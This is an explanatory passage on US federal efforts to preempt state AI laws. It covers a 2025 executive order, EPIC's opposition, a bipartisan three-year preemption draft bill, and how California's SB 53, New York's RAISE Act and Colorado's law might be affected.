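In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has since opposed each federal attempt to override the states and argues that no president or agency can erase their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts can still block particular laws, as the Colorado case showed, and Congress can override them.

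In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress had still not adopted a national standard by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to outlast the November midterm elections, but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

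Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can also let developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal requirement, though New York would still receive copies of the reports.

The draft federal AI bill would override state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). By that description, SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem more likely to be overridden than Colorado's law, which mostly concerns decisions about individuals. States could then keep rules for separate uses but lose those that require a developer to consider a model's risks across its customers. Any replacement would have to come from the federal bill, and Roll Call reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
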